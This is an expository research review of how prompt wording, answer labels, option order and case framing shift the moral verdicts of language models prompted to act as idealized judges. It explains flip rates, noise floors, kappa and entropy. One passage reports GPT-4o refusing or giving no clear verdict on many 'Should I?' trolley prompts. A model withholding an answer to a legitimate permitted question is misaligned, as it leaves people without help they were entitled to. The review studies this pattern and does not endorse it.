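# How prompt wording and idealizing conditions change the moral verdicts of simulated ideal judges

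## What a simulated ideal judge is and how its stability is measured

A simulated ideal judge is a language model prompted to give the moral verdict that an idealized person would give. The designer describes someone impartial, fully informed and unhurried, sets out a case, and asks for that person's verdict. The answer can serve as advice to a reader. A developer could also use it as a label, which is treated as the correct answer when training another model. The wording of one prompt would then affect how the second model judges thousands of cases.

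Anyone relying on such labels needs to know whether the idealization itself changes the verdicts or whether the designer's wording determines them. No published experiment appears to have compared an ideal-judge prompt with a neutral prompt of the same length and tone. The evidence comes from related experiments that vary the question, how the case is told, the character given to the model, or the model itself.

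### From the impartial spectator to the prompted model

The idea of an ideal judge is much older than computers. Adam Smith, in *Of the Foundation of our Judgments concerning our own Sentiments and Conduct*, the third part of his *Theory of Moral Sentiments*, held that people examine their own conduct "as we imagine any other fair and impartial spectator would examine it", dividing themselves into the judge and the person judged. This spectator is still recognizably human. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe explains that people notice that actual onlookers are misinformed or have a stake in the matter, and so imagine one with neither fault.

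In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth turned this figure into a theory of what moral statements mean. On his account, to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer has six qualities: it is omniscient about non-ethical facts, "omnipercipient" (able to picture and use all those facts at once), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise normal. The limit to non-ethical facts matters because, as Ben-Moshe notes, a theory that defined the observer as one who gives the right moral answers would be circular. Kawall (2013) explains that each trait in such lists removes a common flaw in human judgment, such as false belief, missing information, bias in one's own favour or inconsistency. An idealizing condition, a quality or circumstance that a prompt ascribes to the judge to improve its judgment,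 has the same purpose.

Critics have asked how limited humans could know what an ideal observer would approve. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that the theory explains what makes acts right and does not tell anyone to decide cases by impersonating the observer. He adds that predicting the observer's reaction does not require sharing its powers, just as people can predict a bat's behaviour without being able to echolocate. Prompting a model to simulate the observer, however, does turn the theory into a procedure for deciding cases. On the most charitable reading, which borrows Kawall's second point, the model is not omniscient but predicts the verdict of someone who is.

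In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already proposed this kind of prediction as a goal for a very advanced machine. According to a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the machine would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to being who they wish to be, and it would look for the wishes on which humanity converges. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments at its speed, and understand themselves perfectly. The proposal concerns what humanity wants, whereas an ideal-judge prompt concerns one case at a time, but both involve listing improvements to a person and guessing what the improved person would conclude.

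*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a more modest machine, software that gathers facts and recommends the option that best fits the moral criteria its user has entered. A user who cares about animals might ask it for a restaurant and learn which ones avoid intensively farmed meat. Like Firth's observer, the advisor is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but its recommendations depend on the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu chose this design because software needs some criterion for which facts to collect, and because they wanted to respect the user's autonomy. They also proposed basic filters, chosen with the help of moral experts, so that the advisor would never recommend killing or stealing, for instance. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a method for correcting human moral judgments for ignorance,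 confusion and bias, with the allocation of donor kidneys as the test case.

An ideal-judge prompt usually contains no principles from a user, so the moral criteria behind the verdict must come from the model's training or from the designer's description of the judge. Describing the judge as having a quality, such as impartiality, does not give the model that quality. Even in people, trying to be impartial often reinforces prejudice, according to psychological research recounted in *The Partially Impartial Spectator* (2023). The word "simulated" also needs caution, because *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models generalize from similarity of text rather than similarity of meaning.

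### The parts of the prompt

Here is a short invented prompt of the kind in question:

> You are a wise judge of moral questions. You have no stake in the outcome, you know every relevant fact, and you have had as long as you need to reflect. Dana promised to drive her brother to the airport. An hour before they were due to leave, a friend phoned in distress. Dana stayed on the line and her brother missed his flight. Was it permissible for Dana to break her promise? Answer "permissible" or "not permissible", then explain your answer in one paragraph.

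It has six parts, and a designer could have written every one of them differently.

| Part | In the example | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Persona: the character or role the model is to adopt | "a wise judge of moral questions" | "a retired magistrate" |
| Idealizing conditions | no stake, every relevant fact, time to reflect | drop one, or add equal concern for everyone affected |
| Case | Dana, her brother and the phone call | let Dana tell it herself |
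| Question | "Was it permissible…?" | "Was Dana at fault?" |
| Answer options | "permissible", "not permissible" | reverse the order, or add "unclear" |
| Protocol: the layout of the task | one message, fixed answers, verdict before explanation | explanation first, or no fixed answers |

Persona and idealizing conditions can easily overlap. In the example, "wise" describes a character and also implies good judgment, so a designer who adds the whole opening at once cannot tell which words changed the verdict.

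*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) puts the same dilemma to models in three forms: whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do. An ideal-judge prompt is meant to find out what is right, but "What would an ideal judge decide?" is worded as a prediction about behaviour. It may not be interchangeable with asking directly what is right.

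A simulated judge's verdict depends on the model and its settings as well as the prompt. Models commonly pick each piece of text at random from the likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely one. The same prompt can therefore produce different verdicts.

If the reply to Dana's case begins "Not permissible", a script stores those words beside the case. This is simple only because the prompt limited the model to set answers. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) let models reply freely to everyday dilemmas, so they had to use another model to sort the replies into five categories of blame. Two people sorted 100 of the replies as a check and agreed with each other on only 66.1% of them.

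A developer can then train a second model on the stored pairs of case and verdict until it reproduces the verdicts. If the pairs leave out the original prompt, the training data lacks the persona, the conditions and the order of the options. The second model then learns "not permissible" as the answer to Dana's case, with no record that a different opening sentence might have produced the opposite verdict.

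Moral labels can also come from people. Delphi, a model built to give moral judgments, learned from 1.75 million such labels, mostly from crowd workers in the United States. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the criticism that the labels represented a narrow group, yet the developers presented the model as a source of moral judgment. Critics could make this objection because they knew whose judgments the labels were. To assess a simulated ideal judge in the same way, they would need to know the prompt and the model.

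### Verdicts without an answer key

Anyone can correct a model that gives 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, but Dana's case has no answer key. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that "correctness" is undefined for moral verdicts, so a researcher cannot dismiss a changed verdict as random variation around a true answer. Public opinion cannot serve as the answer key either, because the designer idealized the judge to correct for errors in ordinary judgment. A verdict that departs from the majority might be a mistake or the improvement the designer wanted.

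Firth's list offers a partial solution because it includes consistency. Giubilini and Savulescu apply this requirement to a machine, which should give the same output when it has the same moral criteria, the same relevant facts and a request for the same type of advice. If two prompts match in these respects but one yields "permissible" and the other "not permissible", at least one of the verdicts is not the ideal judge's. The test does not require knowing which, but it does require agreement on which changes to a prompt leave the relevant facts the same.

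It is often easy to tell whether a change to a case is morally relevant. If Dana's friend was threatening suicide, or the brother was flying to their father's funeral, the verdict may well need to change, but reversing the two answer options should not affect it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) studies a less obvious kind of irrelevant change, which is to put emotionally charged text before a case without adding any morally relevant facts.

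Other changes are open to dispute. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separate edits that preserve the dilemma, such as a different time of day, from edits that augment it, such as a narrator's remark that most people think she overreacted. Other people's opinions might be evidence about what happened or only pressure on the judge, so a verdict that shifts after such a remark is weak evidence about whether the judge is stable.

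Stable verdicts are not desirable when a change in wording also changes the facts. People regard campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, but the models tested in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* rated the two about equally. Although the descriptions differ by only one word, that difference should have changed the models' verdicts.

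Idealizing conditions don't fit the consistency test well. "You have no stake in the outcome" adds no fact about Dana, so by that test it should leave the verdict unchanged. But the designer included the sentence to improve the verdict, and it would serve no purpose if it never changed anything. When the verdict does change, the cause may be the condition described or the solemn tone and extra length of the text. Separating these causes requires placebo wording, which matches the idealizing text in length and tone but describes no condition relevant to moral judgment.

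### Flip rate, noise floor, kappa and entropy

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when one feature of the prompt changes. For example, a model might judge 200 cases twice, once with "permissible" listed first and once with it listed second. If its verdict differs in 30 cases, the flip rate is 30/200, or 15%.

Some of those 30 verdicts might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is run again. If 16 of the 200 verdicts differ between two identical runs, the floor is 8%. The floor varies by model. On dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3.

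Now suppose that reversing the options had flipped 16 verdicts instead of 30. The flip rate would then equal the floor of 8%, as one would expect if the order of the options made no difference, but the order could still have an effect. Suppose the model always gives the same answer on 168 of the cases and gives each answer half the time on the other 32. Two identical runs will then differ on about 16 cases, with roughly as many verdicts moving one way as the other. If reversing the options makes the model answer "permissible" on all 32, about 16 verdicts will again differ from the first run, but all of them will have moved towards "permissible". Interpreting a flip rate therefore requires its floor and the number of flips in each direction. It also requires enough cases, because with 200, sampling error alone puts a margin of roughly four percentage points either side of an 8% rate.

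Disagreements must also be counted the same way for the noise floor as for the flip rate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the unchanged prompt three times and counted a case as unstable unless all three verdicts matched. If a model answers "permissible" with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), while three runs fail to match with probability 3p(1 − p), which is 1.5 times as high. Their average floor of 8.3% therefore corresponds to about 5.5% between two runs, or slightly more because their scheme had five possible verdicts. They consider the 7.5% flip rate for trivial edits to the text largely within the noise, but it would be somewhat above a two-run floor.

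Flip rates also hide how much agreement comes cheaply. If a model answers "permissible" to nearly everything, two prompts will agree on most cases whatever they contain. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of verdicts would match if each kept its proportions of answers but the two were otherwise unrelated. If two prompts agree on 80 of 100 cases, the flip rate is 20%, but kappa also depends on how often each prompt gives each answer. When each gives "permissible" half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. When each gives "permissible" 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ falls to 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement,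 and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Researchers use the same statistic for human raters. The two people who agreed on 66.1% of free replies had a kappa of 0.57, which rose to 0.76 when they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator.

Normalized entropy describes a single case under a single prompt. The researcher runs the prompt many times and measures how widely the verdicts spread over the K available answers:

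NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that gave answer k, and an answer that never occurs contributes nothing to the sum. If the prompt offers two answers, ten runs that all return "permissible" give an entropy of 0, an even split gives 1, and a nine-to-one split gives about 0.47. The same nine-to-one split gives about 0.20 if the prompt offers five answers, so entropies from prompts with different numbers of answers are not directly comparable.

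Entropy measures how much a model's verdicts on a case vary across repeated runs of the same prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva computed it for 200 dilemmas and found that verdicts on high-entropy cases were the most likely to flip under later edits. Any flip rate therefore depends partly on the mix of cases, and the same model with the same prompt will appear more stable on a test set of clear-cut cases than on one of hard cases.

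## How question wording, answer words and option order move the verdict

The prompt about Dana asked, "Was it permissible for Dana to break her promise?", and offered two answers in a fixed order. It could instead have asked whether breaking the promise was wrong. A judge who thinks Dana did nothing wrong would answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, but language models often answer both with the same word.

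### "No" to opposite questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how language models and people respond to moral dilemmas, and reports two biases in the models. The first is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than the same harm from doing nothing, which was stronger in the models than in people. The second is yes–no bias, a tendency to favour one of the two answer words whatever the question, which the people in the study did not show.

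In an example from 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. You are asked either whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it rather than help. Someone who answers "no" to both questions stays on the call under the first wording and leaves it under the second. Omission bias could explain staying but not leaving, because answering "no" to the second question rejects inaction.

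The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good, and they usually endorsed inaction in dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule. In a preregistered second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found this omission bias again, along with a tendency to answer "no" even when the rephrased question concerned the same physical action. GPT-4o was the exception among the four models, which also included GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases strongly in more naturalistic dilemmas, while the human participants did not.

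The researchers also tested when in training the biases arise. According to PsyPost, they compared three related models: Llama 3.1 after pretraining, when it has only learned to continue text; the chatbot version of Llama 3.1; and Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed the biases. This suggests that the biases come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but the researchers compared models from only one family, so other developers' models may not pick up the biases at the same stage. The finding matters for simulated judges because a designer would normally use a chatbot version, which follows instructions more reliably than a pretrained model.

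### Separating the verdict from the word and its place

Suppose the question about Dana ends with "Answer yes or no", and "no" is the verdict against Dana. If the designer instead asks "Was it wrong?", the verdict against Dana becomes "yes". This changes both the answer word and its position in the options, from second to first. If a model's verdict changes between the two questions, the designer cannot tell whether the word or its position was responsible.

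*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these features independently across 20 established dilemmas about sacrificial harm, omission, redistribution and assisted dying. In each dilemma, a simple weighing of costs and benefits favours one course of action and a moral rule favours another. The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, many at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million prompts. The prompts described no persona or idealizing conditions, so the results concern default verdicts. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas because two that involved vets triggered refusals from some providers.

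Huang's basic unit is a pair of prompts that pose the same decision and differ in one feature of the response. Applied to Dana, let p₊ be the share of runs that find her act permissible when "yes" means permissible, and p₋ the share that find it permissible when "no" means permissible. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's stance on the case and b the pull of the answer word. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Was it permissible?" in 30 runs out of 100, and "no" to "Was it wrong?" in 90 out of 100. Then p₊ = 0.30 and p₋ = 0.90, which gives z = 0.20 and b = −0.60. Asking only the first question would have produced a clear verdict against Dana, and asking only the second an even clearer one in her favour. Together, the answers show a slight lean towards "permissible" and a strong pull towards the word "no". A model that judged the act permissible in 60% of runs under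 either question would have the same z, but with b = 0.

An apparent pull towards "no" may be a pull towards whichever option comes last. Huang therefore measured b twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first. Swapping the order reverses the sign of the position pull but doesn't change the word pull, so half the sum of the two measurements gives the word pull and half their difference gives the position pull.

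Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched off had the largest apparent bias of any configuration. With "yes" printed first, b was −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. Negative values mean that the model tended towards "no" and towards the last option. In "yes or no", both biases favour "no". In "no or yes", they oppose each other, and the total is −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. Reversing the options would therefore have roughly halved the apparent bias but left most of the word bias in place. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, with a total of −0.74. Both estimates are less certain than the others because Huang could not decode all of the two models' planned answers.

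The direction of the position pull can change with the model and the answer labels. In the yes/no prompts, the two Gemini configurations favoured the first option, and every Claude configuration with a sizable position pull favoured the last. For the same model, the direction could reverse when other labels replaced "yes" and "no". A designer therefore can't assume that an order effect measured with one pair of labels will hold for another.

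### Affirming whatever the question proposes

GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the newer models, looked almost unbiased on the same test. Without reasoning, its apparent bias was −0.08 and its word pull −0.03, and neither differed clearly from zero. However, answering "yes" in such a test means both choosing that word and affirming what the question proposes, so a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" can cancel out.

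To separate them, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B". In Dana's case, A might stand for affirming the proposal in the question and B for rejecting it. The experiment varied which letter stood for which answer, which option came first, and which way round the question was worded. Any remaining preference for affirming is therefore a preference for affirming itself, not for a particular word, letter or position. Huang calls this verdict attachment. Luna had the largest of any configuration, at +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58).

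If Luna would otherwise split evenly on a case, a pull of that size would produce a verdict of "permissible" in about 71% of runs when the question is whether the act was permissible, and in about 29% when the question is whether it was wrong. The same difference would appear between asking whether an ideal judge would allow the act and asking whether the judge would condemn it. Luna's attachment also appeared with other sets of labels and at every reasoning setting, with all fifteen estimates between 0.16 and 0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 had attachments of 0.26 and 0.32 at two settings. Huang does not treat the effect as sycophancy, because the prompts contained no user opinion for the model to agree with.

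An audit that reverses the yes/no question and balances the order of the options would thus rank Sonnet 4.5 last and Luna among the best. Huang also reports that all 23 configurations had at least one component whose 95% interval excluded zero. The intervals are not corrected for the number of components tested, so some would exclude zero by chance, which weakens this evidence. But chance is not a plausible explanation for components as large as −0.70 and +0.42.

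### Close cases and the effect of reasoning

The pulls had little effect on dilemmas where a model's stance was firm. To measure stance without a binary answer, Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course was under 24 combinations of scale and wording. Subtracting the average rating of the rule-following course from that of the cost–benefit course gives a stance, θ, between −1 and 1. The ratings were not perfectly stable either, but their spread across equivalent forms was only 0.10 to 0.21. A logistic curve then relates the stance to the binary answers:

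p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

In this formula, m is the strength of the pull and s sets how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, an exactly undecided model (θ = 0) gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 under the two forms of the question, while a model with θ = 0.8 gives 0.99 and 0.95. The same pull reverses the more likely verdict when the model is undecided but barely changes the probabilities when θ = 0.8. The formula also implies that z always has the same sign as θ, which is why it helps to average over opposite forms of a question.

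This fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that high-entropy cases flip most often. The fitted curves also help distinguish a stable model from one that had few hard cases. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was really stable, because its word pull was small even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas lay near its point of indecision. Gemini 3 Flash also looked stable, but only three dilemmas lay near its point of indecision, and the curves suggest two large pulls in opposite directions.

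Models did not always reason more when asked to. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of prompts and Luna used none on 60.5%. Where models did reason at length, the apparent bias shrank, by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 for Haiku 4.5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed one component of the bias, the position pull, which went from −0.13 to −0.02, but left the word pull in place. In Luna, higher effort settings cut verdict attachment from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22, but the apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so measuring only the apparent bias would have missed this change.

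### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the word "yes", the label "A" or the first position affects the verdict, one remedy is to drop the answer options and let the model reply in free text. Huang described two courses of action to the models, let them state a decision in their own words, and had a separate model record which course they chose, or that they made no clear choice. Across 21 configurations and 23,035 replies, recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one recording model found a choice and the other found none.

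The two people who sorted free replies for van Nuenen and Sachdeva agreed far less often, but Huang's recording models had an easier task because they only had to recognize which of two described courses of action a reply had chosen. A simulated judge that answers in free text will give readable labels only if the prompt describes the possible verdicts just as clearly.

Huang then compared the stance in the free text with the stance in the graded ratings. Across dilemmas, the median correlation was 0.87, and the free text agreed equally well with z from the balanced yes/no questions. So three ways of asking that avoid or cancel the pull of the answer words rank the dilemmas in much the same order. But the correlation could stay at 0.87 even if free text made a model uniformly somewhat more favourable to cost–benefit courses, which could change its verdicts on close cases.

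### Option labels and the order of cases

Many moral tests ask a model to choose between two situations instead of answering yes or no. In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto gave language models similar scenarios and reported their preferences, such as saving more lives or saving people over pets. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated this work with Llama 2 7B and made small changes to the prompt. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of the model's apparent preferences.

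This was partly because the test paired labels with outcomes unevenly. In the generated scenarios, "Case 1" spared the larger group about three times as often as "Case 2" did, so a model that leaned towards "Case 1" for no moral reason would appear to favour saving more lives. With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always gave an invalid answer or chose "(B)", and its apparent values reversed. The same problem could affect a set of ideal-judge labels if, say, the lenient verdict came first more often in one type of case than in another.

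After balancing the scenarios, Oh and Demberg tested eight prompt formats with each pair of labels, 16 in all, on four open models. Their flip rates compare each version with the original "Case 1/Case 2" prompt:

| Model | New labels, "(A)/(B)" | Case labels swapped | Cases swapped | Same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 65.0% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 10.0% | 78.2% | 0.01% |
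| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 36.7% | 19.3% | 12.6% |

The Mistral row shows why it helps to swap labels and situations separately. Swapping the labels while leaving the situations in their printed places changed few answers, but swapping the situations changed most of them. Oh and Demberg read this as a preference for a particular label. If a flip means that the model chose a different situation, a preference for a printed position fits better, because a model that always picked the same label would choose a different situation after either swap.

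The models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and none of the 16 formats repeats the original prompt, so the flips include an unmeasured amount of random variation. For Llama 3.1 70B, changing only the marks that separate the instructions from the cases flipped about 11% of answers. If the separators had no effect, about 11% of answers would flip by chance, and the new labels would account for only about nine percentage points of the 19.8%. The models are also old, and the study discarded refusals, which were common in Llama 2. Its strongest result for this report is the error caused by the unbalanced test set, which could mislead a researcher using any model that favours a label or position.

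### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

"Case 1" and "(A)" differ only as labels, but rewording the question itself may change its meaning. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested two questions about classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from several people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, someone must push a person to their death to stop the trolley. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) had asked models "Should I pull the lever?" and reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more willing to sacrifice one person than GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers.

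Himmelreich repeated this test with four OpenAI models and then replaced "Should I…?" with "Is it morally permissible…?". The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in 100 runs of each prompt.

| Model | Trolley: "Should I?" | Trolley: "permissible?" | Footbridge: "Should I?" | Footbridge: "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 92 |
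| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 2 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 97 | 5 | 9 |

GPT-4o's jump from 14% to 99% mostly replaced refusals and unclear answers, not "no" answers. When asked "Should I?", it refused in 21% of runs, gave no clear answer in 48% and said "no" in only 17%. Himmelreich concludes that the request for personal advice triggered the model's safety training, which hid its willingness to divert the trolley. Counting only "yes" and "no" answers would have shown a nearly even split and hidden how often GPT-4o gave no verdict.

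The footbridge results raise a different problem because Himmelreich treats the prompt variants as equivalent, although "permissible" and "should" mean different things. An act can be permissible without being something a person should do. For example, people may give away their savings but don't have to. GPT-4o-mini could therefore answer, without contradiction, that pushing is permissible and that the user should not push. But its other answers make it unlikely that its answers here reflect this distinction. On the trolley problem, it even answered "yes" to a prompt that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

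Which of the two questions to ask a simulated ideal judge depends on what the label is meant to record. If it is meant to record whether an act is allowed, "What should Dana do?" is the wrong question, even if the answers are stable. If it is meant to record the best course, asking "Was it permissible?" will lead the judge to approve acts it would advise against. A verdict that changes between the two questions does not count against the model until the designer has decided what the label should record.

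Himmelreich also reversed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", which does preserve meaning. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o's "yes" answers stayed at 14%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 100% to 88%. On the footbridge problem, the reversal mostly affected whether o3 gave a verdict at all. Its refusals fell from 55% to 28%, while its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%.

Another prompt described the dilemma in full instead of referring to it by name. This raised the share of "yes" answers on the footbridge from 2% to 71% for o3-mini and from 5% to 43% for o3. Himmelreich's claim that reasoning makes answers robust to wording therefore holds only for the trolley problem. Huang's results suggest this may be because pulling the lever is an easy case for these models, while pushing a person is a close one.

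Answers also changed between dates. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% of 100 runs on 14 March, although the model version and the prompt were identical. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. Measuring noise by running a prompt twice in one afternoon would miss this drift, so a comparison between two wordings needs both to run over the same period.

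### Acting and letting something happen

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *OMIT the Action* that the omission bias Cheung and colleagues reported came from only 13 paired dilemmas. They built a test with 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the action version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend go ahead. In the omission version, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop it. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive in the action version and lets the friend kill it in the omission version. A model whose answers depend only on what happens to the deer must therefore give opposite answers, and Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias.

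| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

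In all three families with two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both questions in a pair less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so least often of all the models. But when pairs with "yes" to both are also counted, its verdict changed with the wording in 29% of pairs, because a bias toward "yes" had replaced much of the bias toward "no".

These rates come from deliberately hard cases. Lee and colleagues had a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of them consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The tested models did not receive these personas. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on the selected pairs, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the valid pairs. Rates on ordinary cases would probably be even lower.

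The test also cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in every prompt. Huang's results make this a serious gap, since a bias towards "no" as strong as Sonnet 4.5's would produce many double "no" answers even in a model with no preference between acting and letting things happen. Adding versions in which "yes" means doing nothing ("Will you let your friend go ahead?") would separate the two.

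Another objection is that answering "no" to both questions need not be a mistake. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with that view could decline both to order a killing and to prevent one. Some judges might also consider it relevant that the friend in the omission version has already decided to act. Utilitarians would reject both points. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better. An ideal judge's verdict on such pairs therefore depends on a moral view that impartiality and full information do not obviously provide.

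Lee and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the bias. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before deciding, lowered the average rate at which it answered "no" to both versions. Asking it to argue against its own tentative answer, or to imagine the opposite version, raised that rate. The two helpful prompts made outcomes more consistent but also produced more "yes" answers to both versions, so the drop in omission bias overstates the improvement. Their success may depend on putting the principle before the verdict.

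### Whether recent models are still oversensitive to wording

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic results in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They rewrote 72 short moral scenarios to change features such as the harm caused or the person's intention, and 727 Americans rated the originals and the rewrites from extremely immoral to extremely moral. Ratings from four models, including GPT-5, correlated with the average human ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 for the originals and 0.89 to 0.95 for the rewrites. The models' average error was not significantly larger on the rewrites.

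This is compatible with the findings of Huang and of Oh and Demberg. Dillion and colleagues tested whether a model's judgment changes when the moral facts change, while the other experiments kept the facts fixed and tested whether the judgment stayed the same. A model can rate a cruel act lower than a kind one and still lean towards "no" on a close case. Dillion and colleagues state that they did not test changes in surface wording or format. They also used numerical ratings, which Huang too found much steadier than yes/no answers.

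Dillion and colleagues mainly dispute *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, which also made meaning-changing edits and found that models failed to follow human judgment. They reply that many of those edits made little sense, as in "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found the edited items more confusing and disagreed more about them. The models' error was 1.08 points larger on these items than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63, and adjusting also for human disagreement reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs, though, the interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one as large as the original. Confusing items explain part of the models' failure, but the reanalysis does not show that they explain all of it.

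The evidence also conflicts on whether newer models are less sensitive to wording and format. Dillion and colleagues cite tests in which larger and frontier models were less sensitive to formatting, and larger models also did better in the Llama and Gemma results. Huang tested more recent models and found that neither size nor release date predicted which would be least biased. Part of the disagreement comes from what each test can detect, since a test of formatting would not reveal Luna's tendency to affirm. But Claude Opus 5 with thinking off still responded to the answer word and to the option's position and label, effects that progress should have removed. The direction of the bias also changed within the Claude family, from a heavy lean towards "no" in Sonnet 4.5 to the largest pull towards "yes" of any configuration in Sonnet 5. A correction calculated for Sonnet 4.5 would therefore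 make Sonnet 5's verdicts worse.

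## How the telling of the case and the layout of the instructions move the verdict

The example prompt describes Dana in the third person, in three sentences. The designer could have written it differently without changing what Dana did. Dana could have told the story herself, or added that her friends think she let her brother down. The prompt could also have asked for the explanation before the verdict, or put the instructions in a separate message.

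Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested both kinds of change on 2,939 dilemmas that people posted on "Am I the Asshole?" between January and March 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B judged them. Each response fell into one of five categories: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the model gives no verdict.

### Rewriting the same dilemma

A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven variants of each post. Three were surface edits, such as removing a minor sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Six added a persuasion cue, such as a statement that the narrator's friends approve or that the narrator has behaved this way before. Two changed what van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the point of view. Gemini did not judge the cases, because a model may favour its own text. The other four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the variants. A verdict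 counted as a flip if it differed from the model's majority verdict over three runs of the original post.

Two reviewers checked 100 variants and found the central conflict intact in every one. They agreed less about unintended changes, which one noted in 19 texts and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that they overlapped on only one text.

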